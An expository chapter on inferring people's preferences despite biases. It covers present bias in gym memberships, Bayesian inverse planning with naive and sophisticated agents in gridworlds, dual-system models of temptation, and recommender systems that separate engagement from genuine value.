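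For the sophisticated agent, the analyst infers the cost of the membership correctly but underestimates the benefit of exercise. Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. The sophisticated agent would tend to sign, because the whole plan is worth 1 at the outset. Under the analyst's inferred values, the plan is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 16.7 = −1.9, so the analyst predicts that the agent will usually refuse. Strotz called such arrangements precommitment. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used.

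### What real gym members did

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for about three years, using billing records and card swipes from each visit. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 for a monthly contract, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. People could also pay $12 a visit or buy ten visits for $100.

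The 866 members who started on an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of $75.26 a month over their first six months and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent would have saved money with the ten-visit pass. Among those who joined early in the study, the average monthly member lost $614 of the $1,423 paid over the whole membership.

An analyst who saw only which contract these people chose and assumed they could predict their own attendance would have concluded that they went at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier make this point as a warning about inferring preferences from contracts alone. An analyst who also saw the attendance records might conclude that people enjoy being members, as in the example.

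DellaVigna and Malmendier found that monthly gym members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. This counts against one explanation they considered, that people keep a membership because it makes them feel virtuous. An annual contract should do that at least as well, so annual members should be at least as likely to stay. Monthly members who did leave waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187.

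Naive present bias can explain the delay. Suppose that cancelling takes $15 worth of effort and saves $1 a day, and that β = 0.7. Cancelling today costs the full $15. Cancelling tomorrow seems to cost only 0.7 × (15 + 1) = $11.20, so the naive member puts it off, then does the same the next day for the same reason. A sophisticated member foresees this and will accept a delay of at most six days, since beyond that 0.7 × (15 + days of delay) exceeds 15.

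In DellaVigna and Malmendier's fuller calculation, the effort of canceling varies from day to day, so even naive members eventually cancel on an easy day. With β = 0.7, the naive model matches the observed delay of more than 60 days. The sophisticated model gives a delay of less than 15 days even with β as low as 0.5. Sophistication could still explain why people chose a flat fee, because free visits make it easier to go, but not why they took so long to cancel.

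The match depends on the assumed effort, and the naive model stops fitting if the effort varies much more from day to day. A time-consistent member could also wait 60 days if cancelling were unpleasant enough. But by DellaVigna and Malmendier's formula, someone who has stopped going and is losing $2.33 a day would wait that long only if, on at least four days out of five, cancelling were about $140 more trouble than on the easiest day. It is hard to believe that writing a short letter varies that much in difficulty. Delays alone would prove little, so the argument needs this outside knowledge about the effort of cancelling. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives an example in which a time-consistent person completes a task at almost the same times as someone with β = 0.7 for whom the task takes a different amount of effort.

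A survey of 48 people in a California shopping mall measured expectations more directly. Those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while attendance in the club records averaged 4.17 visits a month. At 9.5 visits a month, a flat fee of $70 to $85 would make sense. But the survey did not track respondents' later attendance, so the comparison is between two different groups of people.

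The survey also asked respondents to imagine expecting to go five times a month, and to choose between a $70 monthly contract and ten-visit passes at $10 a visit. Thirty chose the passes. The other 18 preferred to pay $70 for about $50 worth of visits, so some people may simply like flat fees.

DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations. They rejected risk aversion because the sums are too small, which is Rabin's argument from the previous section. Forgetting to cancel could explain the delays but not the high price per visit in the first months. They thought either naivety about self-control or overestimated efficiency could explain all the findings. In the second explanation, members wrongly expect to get better at doing things like going to the gym and cancelling contracts, and present bias need not play any part.

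Pressure from sales staff could explain the choice of contract and some of the delay, but not the survey answers. Ignorance of the cheaper option is a less plausible explanation, because members of one health insurance plan had to consult a list showing both a discounted contract and a $6 price per visit. Those who took the monthly contract still paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

There is fairly strong evidence that gym members overestimated how often they would go and expected to cancel sooner than they did, but weaker evidence that hyperbolic discounting was the cause. The cause matters for inferring what they wanted. A member who skips the gym because of present bias may be acting against their own long-run preference. But if they overestimated their efficiency and found that exercise takes more effort than they expected, they may be right to stay at home.

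### Why sophistication is hard to read

Present bias is easier to detect in naive people, who make plans and then abandon them. Sophisticated people anticipate the bias and change their behaviour in advance, sometimes in ways that look nothing like present bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who goes to the cinema on Saturdays. Over the next four weeks the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. In one version of the story they must miss one film to write a report, which earns the same reward whenever they do it. In another, they have a coupon for a single film and can't afford to pay for any others. The present-biased people have β = 1/2:

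| Person | Writes the report in | Uses the coupon in |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | week 1 | week 4 |
| Naive | week 4 | week 3 |
| Sophisticated | week 2 | week 1 |

Foresight helps the sophisticated person with the report. They know that in week 3 they would put it off again and miss the best film, so they write it in week 2. With the coupon, foresight makes things worse. They know that in week 3 they would take the film worth 8 instead of waiting for the one worth 13. Waiting in week 2 would therefore get them the film worth 8, which counts for only 4 at that point, so they would take the film worth 5. In week 1 that film counts for only 2.5, so they take the one worth 3.

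An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would infer that someone who spends their only coupon on the worst film either likes it best or has a weekly δ below 0.6, which would make a film three weeks away count for less than 22 percent of its value. No δ explains choosing week 2 for the report, because week 2 beats week 1 only if δ is below 0.6 and beats week 3 only if δ is above 0.625. The analyst would have to treat that choice as noise or conclude that this person prefers the first film to the second.

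Sophisticated people can even look more diligent than people with no bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the best day to write a paper is Saturday. The sophisticated person writes it on Friday, because they know that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

The same difficulty arises when people plan a route. In Evans and colleagues' example, Beth wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She expects to give in if she walks past it, so she takes a longer route. An observer could reasonably conclude that she likes long walks. If the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, the observer could also conclude that she set out for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

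If roadworks block the longer route, Beth may appear to have the opposite preference. Unless she values the café enough to resist temptation on the way, she will go straight to another doughnut shop closer to where she started. She expects to end up eating doughnuts anyway, so she might as well save herself the walk. An analyst who doesn't allow for sophistication would see her choose the café one week and doughnuts the next, and might conclude that her tastes had changed.

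## Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An analyst who watches Beth take the long way to the café doesn't know whether doughnuts tempt her, whether she expects to be tempted, or whether she has heard that the noodle shop is closed. Evans and colleagues treat all of these as unknowns, along with how much she likes each restaurant, and infer them together. The analyst writes a model of a planner with adjustable biases, then works out which settings would make the observed behaviour likely.

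### A planner with adjustable biases

The planner is the noisy-rational model with an extra variable, the delay d, which counts how many steps into the future an imagined action lies:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

EU stands for expected utility. Its first term is the hyperbolically discounted reward for action a in situation s. The second is the utility the agent expects afterwards, averaged over the possible next situations s′ and the actions a′ that the agent expects to take in them. Because the formula refers to itself, the computer follows it to the end of the episode, where no rewards remain, and adds up the rewards on the way back.

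When the agent really acts, d is 0. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. Three steps before a fork in the road, a naive agent predicts its choice at the fork using d = 3, while a sophisticated agent uses d = 0, its actual value at the fork.

In the model, each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one. For illustration, suppose that doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, that the café is worth nothing on arrival and 18 one step later, and that k = 1:

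| Destination | Value from the start | Value at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Café, short route (6 steps) | 2.25 | 3.60 |
| Doughnut shop on that route (4 steps) | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Café, long route (8 steps) | 1.80 | – |
| Nearer doughnut shop, in another direction (3 steps) | 1.70 | – |

The naive agent sets off for the café by the short route, reaches the fork three steps later, and turns off for doughnuts. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would also turn off for doughnuts, which are worth 1.33 when viewed from the start, so it takes the long route instead.

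The noise in the first formula also removes a technical difficulty. Skalse and Abate show that without noise, a sophisticated agent's rewards and discounting don't always determine the values of its actions. With k = 1, an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 next period, but one period earlier it values them at 1/2 and 2/3. The earlier self therefore cares which one the later self takes, but the model without noise doesn't specify this. The noisy-rational formula splits ties evenly, so Evans and colleagues' model makes a definite prediction for each agent.

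Agents may also be wrong about the world. Each agent starts with a probability for every possible state of the world, such as a 90 percent chance that the noodle shop is open, and updates it by Bayes' rule when it observes something relevant. It plans by averaging over these possibilities, so even an unbiased agent can walk to a shop that turns out to be closed.

### Working backwards from choices

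This model defines an agent by its beliefs, reward function, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), discount rate k and choice precision α. Before seeing any behaviour, the analyst gives every combination of these a prior probability. Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors, so every value of each unknown within set limits starts out equally likely. The analyst then multiplies each combination's prior by the probability that such an agent would have done what the observed agent did, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

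Evans and colleagues wrote the agent in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. Programs in such a language can make random choices, and the language can also compute which inputs probably led to a given output. They restricted each continuous unknown to a grid of values and enumerated the combinations, so the posterior is exact for that grid. A researcher can add another bias by rewriting part of the agent's code, without changing the inference procedure.

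The earlier example of the tempting option shows how this can separate a bias from a preference. The person usually took the temptation, worth 8, on the spot, and the three explanations in the table below fitted that equally well. (This example uses present bias, so β does the job of k.)

If the person chooses before either option is available, present bias shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so it no longer favours the temptation. A person with β = 0.7 compares 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 with 0.7 × 10 = 7, and takes the later option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) = 0.802. An unbiased person who values the later option at 7 still compares 8 with 7, and takes the later option with probability 0.269. A single commitment to the later option is therefore about 3 times as likely under β = 0.7 as under no bias (0.802 / 0.269), while a single commitment to the temptation is 3.7 times as likely under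 no bias.

| Explanation | Chooses the temptation on the spot | Chooses the later option in advance | Posterior after one such choice | Posterior after 8 such choices out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, later option worth 7 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 13% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.7, later option worth 10 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 40% | 81% |
| β = 0.5, later option worth 14 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 47% | 18% |

The posteriors are based on equal prior probabilities for the three explanations and α = 1. After ten choices made in advance, the analyst is 99.8 percent sure that the later option is better, but much less sure by how much.

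### Inferences about diners

Evans and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent walks to a restaurant. In one episode the agent, Alice, heads for the vegetarian café but turns off at a doughnut shop, even though an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. The model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she would not have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnuts.

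The numbers in the illustration show how tight such limits can be. A naive agent without noise follows Alice's path only if the café's delayed reward is between 13.6 and 18.3. A sophisticated agent takes Beth's detour only if the reward is between 17 and 18.3, because below 17 the nearer doughnut shop is the better plan and above 18.3 the agent can walk past the temptation without giving in. If the analyst's prior for this reward is uniform from 0 to 40, only about 3 percent of the prior falls in the range that produces the detour. An explanation that works only in such a narrow range gets a low posterior, even if it fits perfectly within that range.

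The model assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent with two doughnut visits and one café visit prefers the café. This figure also depends on the route. The agent reached the café by Beth's detour, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation but not for someone who simply likes doughnuts best. The same person could give in to temptation on the other two outings. A model without time-inconsistency has to treat the café visit as noise, and it also makes only vague predictions about where the agent will eat next.

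### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Nobody can look up what a figure on a grid prefers, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. They recruited the judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ran three experiments. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a report on the grant that funded the work, they used people's inferences about simple everyday situations as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive.

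In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and had already seen two episodes in which the agent seemed to prefer the café. They rated four supplied explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. Wanting variety, liking long walks and simply preferring doughnuts got lower ratings. People evidently find temptation a natural explanation when they already know what someone prefers and the explanation is suggested to them. But the experiment hardly tested whether people can infer the preference, since the earlier episodes had already revealed it.

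In the second experiment, 31 people saw a version of Alice's path and 40 saw a version of Beth's, this time without earlier episodes or any assurance that the agent knew which restaurants were open. They explained the behaviour in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into four categories. Two were false beliefs: the agent didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, or wrongly thought the noodle shop was open. The others were a preference for one doughnut shop over the other, and time-inconsistency. For both paths, the model and the participants had the same top three categories.

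That agreement is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items share their top three a quarter of the time. Both the participants and the model also rated false beliefs and plain preferences above time-inconsistency, which is more informative. Evans and colleagues attribute the model's low score for time-inconsistency to the narrow range of utilities that this explanation requires.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings and judged whether the agent preferred the café or the doughnut shop. Fifty-four percent chose the café, which is close to the model's 0.59. But that is 27 people, and if everyone had answered by tossing a coin, at least 27 would have chosen the café about one time in three. The paper gives a 95 percent margin of 7 points, which looks like one standard error. The correct margin is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere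 from 40 to 68 percent.

The two numbers also measure different things. The model's 0.59 is how confident one reasoner should be, while 54 percent is the share of people who gave a particular answer. If every participant had reasoned as the model does and then named the likelier preference, all 50 would have said the café. The result still counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since about half the participants did not follow it.

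A more basic problem with using human judges as the standard is that people might explain behaviour by temptation because the story is familiar, even when it is false, and a model that agreed with them would then be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. The grant proposal that Kumar reproduces had promised to test the algorithm on real-world data and compare its inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences. In these three experiments, participants judged a fictional character instead of themselves.

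### False beliefs that look like biases

The second experiment also shows why adding beliefs to the model makes biases harder to detect. Beth's detour past the closed noodle shop could mean that she was avoiding doughnuts, or that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The model gives some probability to each explanation, and the split depends on the analyst's prior probability that she knew. Someone choosing a restaurant voucher for Beth would need to know which explanation was right.

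Sometimes no choice between the available options can distinguish a belief from a bias. In the earlier example, with a temptation worth 8 and a later option worth 10, a person might have no present bias but believe that anything not handed over immediately has a 30 percent chance of falling through. On the spot, they would compare 8 with 0.7 × 10 = 7. In advance, they would compare 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 with 7. A person with β = 0.7 makes the same comparisons, so the choices have the same probabilities under both explanations, and the posterior odds between the explanations always equal the prior odds.

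The later option is worth 10 under both explanations, so the analyst would get its value right but might still give bad advice. A commitment device could help someone with present bias, while someone with a false belief needs better information. If three offers in ten really do fall through, the person isn't making a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result about what can't be inferred from behaviour.

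The method can also find only the biases included in its list of possible agents. Evans and colleagues' agents discount hyperbolically or not at all, and they foresee all of their own inconsistency or none of it. The list omits resolute, partially naive and loss-averse agents. The posterior probabilities add up to 1 even if every agent on the list is wrong, so the method would identify a loss-averse person as whichever listed agent resembled them most.

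A programmer could add loss aversion, but probably no one could write a complete list of biases. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that there are many ways to build an agent with preferences and biases, and that none seems universal, because what we call biases are mathematically quite different objects. Loss aversion changes how much an outcome counts, hyperbolic discounting changes how much its timing counts, and overconfidence changes what a person expects to happen. Shah and colleagues explore learning the planner from data instead of listing its biases.

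### Agents who plan badly

The false beliefs and temptations above affect what an agent plans for, but people also plan badly because planning is hard. Evans and Goodman extended the approach to some of these cases in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). Kumar reports that one concise model covered all the biases they tried, and that an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour makes errors that "can get arbitrarily bad".

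One of their examples, which Evans and colleagues also presented in their conference slides, is again about procrastination. A person can promise a friend comments on a paper due in eight days. Writing the comments lowers the person's utility by 1, once, and each day after that until the deadline adds R. Each day between promising and delivering subtracts a tiny amount. The observed person promises immediately and then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

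Without noise, a time-consistent person never does this. Someone who promises on the first day and works on the second has six days of benefit left, so the plan is worth carrying out if 6R is more than about 1. A time-consistent person therefore does the work if R is above roughly 0.17 and never promises if R is below that. For a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, putting the work off until tomorrow makes its cost feel like 0.5 instead of 1 and gives up one day's benefit, which counts for R/2. They therefore put it off every day if R is below 1. If R is also above 0.5, they make the promise straight away, because they expect to do the work tomorrow.

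So for this naive person, helping the friend could be worth three to six times the maximum that an analyst who assumes no bias would infer. Evans and Goodman found a difference in the same direction. Both of their models inferred a low value for helping, but the one that allowed for discounting inferred a higher value. The model without discounting could also explain why anyone would promise to help and then not do it only if choices were very noisy.

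In another example, a hiker named John chooses a spectacular peak with a small risk of disaster over a shorter, safer one. Evans and Goodman consider that he may have planned by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging them. If the risk is 1 percent and he imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them is a disaster, in which case his choice does not show how he weighs the view against his life. An analyst who assumes that John calculated exactly must conclude that the extra enjoyment matters to him at least 1 percent as much as avoiding disaster. If dying is extremely bad, the inferred value of the view is absurdly high.

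They also model two kinds of short-sighted agents. Some ignore every reward beyond a certain number of steps, and others ignore the value of anything they might learn beyond a certain point. A person who eats at restaurant A every night may love it, or may not have considered that one visit to B could improve a hundred later dinners.

### Beyond small maps

Enumeration quickly becomes impractical. Even a model with two rewards for each of four restaurants, beliefs about two of the restaurants, and the parameters k and α has 12 unknowns. With ten possible values for each unknown, there are a trillion candidate agents, and the computer has to work out a plan for every one.

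Later work has mostly avoided this by sampling candidates or choosing biases that are quick to compute. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planners with limited resources and uses sampling to infer their goals, even from plans that fail or backtrack. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers how long an agent thinks before acting. A search that looks 20 steps ahead computes the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so testing every budget takes little more computation than testing the largest.

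In simulated mazes where the agents really did have limited foresight, this method predicted 44 percent of moves, against 20 percent for a noisy-rational model. With human data the gains were much smaller:

| Human data | Noisy-rational or best earlier model | Inferred thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Describing colours, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Describing colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
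| Chess moves, players grouped by rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The colour data came from 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used about 6 million moves to learn how people play and how good positions are, then fitted the thinking budgets on another 75,000. The inferred budgets rose with players' ratings and with the time allowed per move. This is better evidence than the small gain in accuracy, because the time allowed is an independent measure of how long people could think. But the chess study assumed that everyone wanted to win, so it inferred players' limitations without also having to infer their preferences.

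Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, likewise assume a known goal. Their simulated agent has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, then turn towards the matching object at the end of a corridor. Some agents forget what they saw and go back to check, which an analyst who assumed perfect memory might mistake for liking the room. The method tracks a sample of possible memories and forgetting rates, since an exact calculation would grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The average error in its estimate of the forgetting rate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps. In one run the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because agents with different memories can act alike. Zhu and colleagues also gave the method the layout of the maze and the form that forgetting takes, neither of which an analyst of real people would know.

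*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to foresight that varies with the situation. Other researchers use language models for parts of the inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what an agent might prefer in a world of restaurants that may be open or closed, much like Beth's. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely each action would be under a given goal and belief. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a system called AutoToM that chooses the relevant variables automatically, where some earlier systems needed a person to specify them.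 This saves a good deal of programming, but these systems concentrate on goals and beliefs, not on biases such as hyperbolic discounting.

All of these studies use far less data than the noisy-rational application that Rawat and Rust describe, which covers 110 million Google Maps trips. Longer records would also make it less plausible that a person's policy stays fixed, an assumption that hardly matters over three outings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues make this assumption, as do several later researchers. Someone who gives in to doughnuts every day for a month and then starts taking the long way round has probably learned something about themselves. A method that assigns one type to the whole record has to classify them as naive or sophisticated throughout, and treat any behaviour that doesn't fit as noise.

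## Modelling temptation as two systems within one person

The diners in Evans and colleagues' model have one set of values, and they detour for doughnuts because nearby rewards count for more. Another kind of model gives each person two sets of values. An impulsive system (system 1) responds to whatever appeals now, while a deliberate system (system 2) pursues longer-term goals. The two share control of behaviour, and the analyst tries to infer system 2's goals.

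### How the two systems settle a choice

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, describes a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0. System 2 values the doughnut at −1, because it breaks the diet, and the kale at 1. (Talk of two systems in conflict is shorthand, and doesn't imply two little people inside the head.)

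Overriding an impulse takes effort. In the model, this control cost is proportional to how far the choice falls short of system 1's favourite option, and the dieter picks the option with the highest score:

score(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' reward functions, and ψ measures how hard self-control is for this person. The doughnut scores −1 and the kale scores 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is below 2.

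Discounting also matters when the dieter orders a snack for tomorrow. Both systems discount exponentially, but system 1 discounts more steeply. If the daily discount factors are δ₁ = 0.6 and δ₂ = 0.99, the doughnut scores −0.99 and the kale scores 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so the dieter orders kale if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 eats a doughnut today but orders kale for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter might.

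Present bias is a special case of this model, in which both systems value every outcome alike and system 1 ignores the future. An immediate reward then has a weight of 1 + ψ and a later one has a weight of 1, apart from system 2's ordinary discounting. This is equivalent to β = 1/(1 + ψ), so a β of 0.7 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.43.

Unlike a discounting model, the general model assumes that one person can value the same outcome in two ways at the same moment. It can therefore describe conflicts that don't involve delay, such as those over risk or generosity. In this model, the act of resisting temptation also lowers a person's score. A dieter with ψ = 1.5 always chooses the kale but scores −0.5, and would score 1 if no doughnut were on offer. This dieter has a reason to pay someone to take the doughnut away, while a present-biased person who was sure to resist it would not.

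### Working backwards from a compromise

Peysakhovich extends the model to Markov decision problems, in which each action leads to a new situation with its own choices. The control cost now depends on system 1's forecast of later choices. A naive system 1 forecasts that its highest-ranked plan will be followed from the next step onwards, while a sophisticated one correctly forecasts what the person will do. (In the discounting models, "naive" and "sophisticated" described the whole person.) If system 1 is sophisticated, the person in effect maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the total discounted rewards that systems 1 and 2 assign to a policy.

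In a small gridworld with ψ = 5, both kinds of agent walk around the doughnut to reach the kale. The sophisticated agent passes one step away from the doughnut, because walking past a doughnut it will refuse anyway takes no extra effort. In the naive agent, system 1 treats every step past the doughnut as a lost chance to eat it, so the agent saves effort by making a much wider detour.

The adapted algorithm infers the rewards by finding the pair of reward functions, one for each system, that makes the observed moves most likely under the noisy-rational formula. Each guess requires computing a new plan, and methods that improved a guess in small steps gave poor answers, so Peysakhovich used a global search.

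The simulation gave each method 50 noisy paths and the true discount factors, and Peysakhovich averaged the results over 16 repetitions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred that both kinds of agent liked doughnuts, because agents that started near the doughnut ate it. An assistant relying on that inference would offer doughnuts to a dieter whose system 2 would rather have nothing. When the assumed model matched the agent, the adapted algorithm correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The sophisticated model also ranked the snacks correctly for naive agents, but the naive model ranked them incorrectly for sophisticated agents.

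This recovery works only if the two systems have different discount factors. If δ₁ and δ₂ were equal, only the sum r₂ + ψr₁ would affect behaviour. The doughnut would be worth −1 + 5 = 4 and the kale 1, and the dieter would act exactly like someone who loves doughnuts and has no inner conflict. An analyst studying real people would have to estimate the discount factors, which were given in the simulation.

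Peysakhovich also presents the algorithm as a way to test whether someone has two systems, but reports no test statistic. One could fit the one-system and two-system models to the same behaviour and check whether the two-system model fits better by more than its extra parameters would explain. A hyperbolic discounter might also pass that test, since the sum of two exponential curves can look much like a hyperbola.

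### When people stay longer

When a guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips, the host may not know whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms face the same problem, even when the people running them only want to make users happy.

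In their model, a user views a stream of items. Each item is worth v to system 2 while the user's interest lasts, and takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. Once it has run out, the user would like to leave, but with probability p the last item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically views another. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The averages are:

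items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows these averages and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose a platform starts with the content in the first row and tries out some changes:

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
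| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length, but one change made the user better off by 3 and the other worse off by 3. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness because sessions keep getting longer, the user suddenly quits. The last row involves no temptation. A long series of instructional videos can take more time than a single good one and be less useful.

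Moreishness is not always harmful. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the net benefit rises to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where the user views 6.2 items. But a platform that maximised viewing would raise p to 0.905, where the user views 14.5 items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that longer use is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

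The platform cannot tell from session length alone which row it is in, so they suggest other observations, such as a survey of how satisfied people were after each session. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. Rising satisfaction is weaker evidence that it isn't. In the third row, a session of 20 items leaves the user better off by 5.2 on average and a session of 10 by 2.1, because long sessions are often ones in which interest lasted. People surveyed would report more satisfaction with their longer sessions, even though temptation had cut the average benefit from 5 to 2.

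Asking people how long they meant to stay is more direct. In the second row they would say eight items, and in the third, five. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed, since people who never visit have no unwanted viewing.

Behaviour can help too. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, temptation is a likely cause. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so people who leave straight after one had probably already lost interest. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences require designers to know roughly how breaks and autoplay affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues say designers cannot learn this from the data alone.

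### Estimating the split from platform data

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer value from return visits instead of time spent. They assume that each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, and that a useful visit has a longer-lasting effect than a merely tempting one:

visit rate = μ + the sum over past visits of [m × c₁ × exp(−c₁ × t) + u × c₂ × exp(−c₂ × t)]

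Here μ is the background rate, t is the time since the past visit, and m and u are the average numbers of further visits that its temptation and its usefulness directly trigger. Both m and u depend on what the person saw. In most of the experiments the decay rates c₁ and c₂ were 4 and 1, so after one unit of time 2 percent of the tempting effect and 37 percent of the useful effect remained.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind would determine both effects if the decay rates differ, the content varies enough, and what a person sees does not depend on the timing of their earlier visits. A recommender that updates after every visit would normally violate the last condition.

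Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It recovered the two sets of preferences when the decay rates were far apart, but made very large errors when they were equal. Recommendations based on the inferred usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while recommendations based on engagement lost about half of it when impulses and goals conflicted even slightly. The test of different decay rates used more than a million visits by one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help only if those users share the same goals and temptations.

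The method also leaves out long-term addiction. The smoker from the first section goes back for cigarettes every day for years, so by this measure cigarettes would look extremely useful.

Ratings are another source of evidence. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes that both choices and ratings mix an item's inherent value (its "enrichment") with its temptation, but that ratings give more weight to enrichment. Suppose enrichment has a weight of three quarters in ratings and one quarter in choices, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 then gets a rating score of 6.5 and a choice score of 3.5. An analyst who knows the weights can solve the two equations to recover the 8 and the 2, while one who treats the rating as a direct measure of enrichment would get 6.5 instead of 8.

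Recommending whatever has the highest enrichment doesn't work well, because people may not choose it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Their recommender also accounts for what people would do instead. It might suggest an entertaining science programme to someone likely to gamble online, and something dull to a student who should be revising.

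In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this recommender beat four simpler ones in every scenario that Anwar and colleagues reported, even when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past data. They then used the MovieLens collection of 32 million film ratings. The ratings were real, but they simulated which films people had been offered, assumed that temptation did not affect ratings, and calculated the benefits from their own fitted model rather than measuring them in real users. They also cite field evidence from Twitter, where Smitha Milli and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with political tweets selected by stated preferences than with those selected by engagement. That finding supports the distinction between engagement and considered preference, but it is not evidence for this way of estimating it.

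Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, infer the workings of both systems from choices alone. In their model, system 2 takes control with a fixed probability and picks the best option in its ranking. Otherwise system 1 picks at random, with a higher chance of picking options that are more attractive to it. They prove that choice frequencies from every pair and every set of three options determine the ranking, the attractiveness of each option to system 1 and the probability that system 2 is in control. On an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, the model fitted better than the noisy-rational model and several others.

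Even if the model fits well, the consistent part of someone's behaviour may not come from deliberation. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes a person who sometimes follows a recommended ranking and otherwise chooses at random. It would also describe a person whose consistent choices come from a bad habit.

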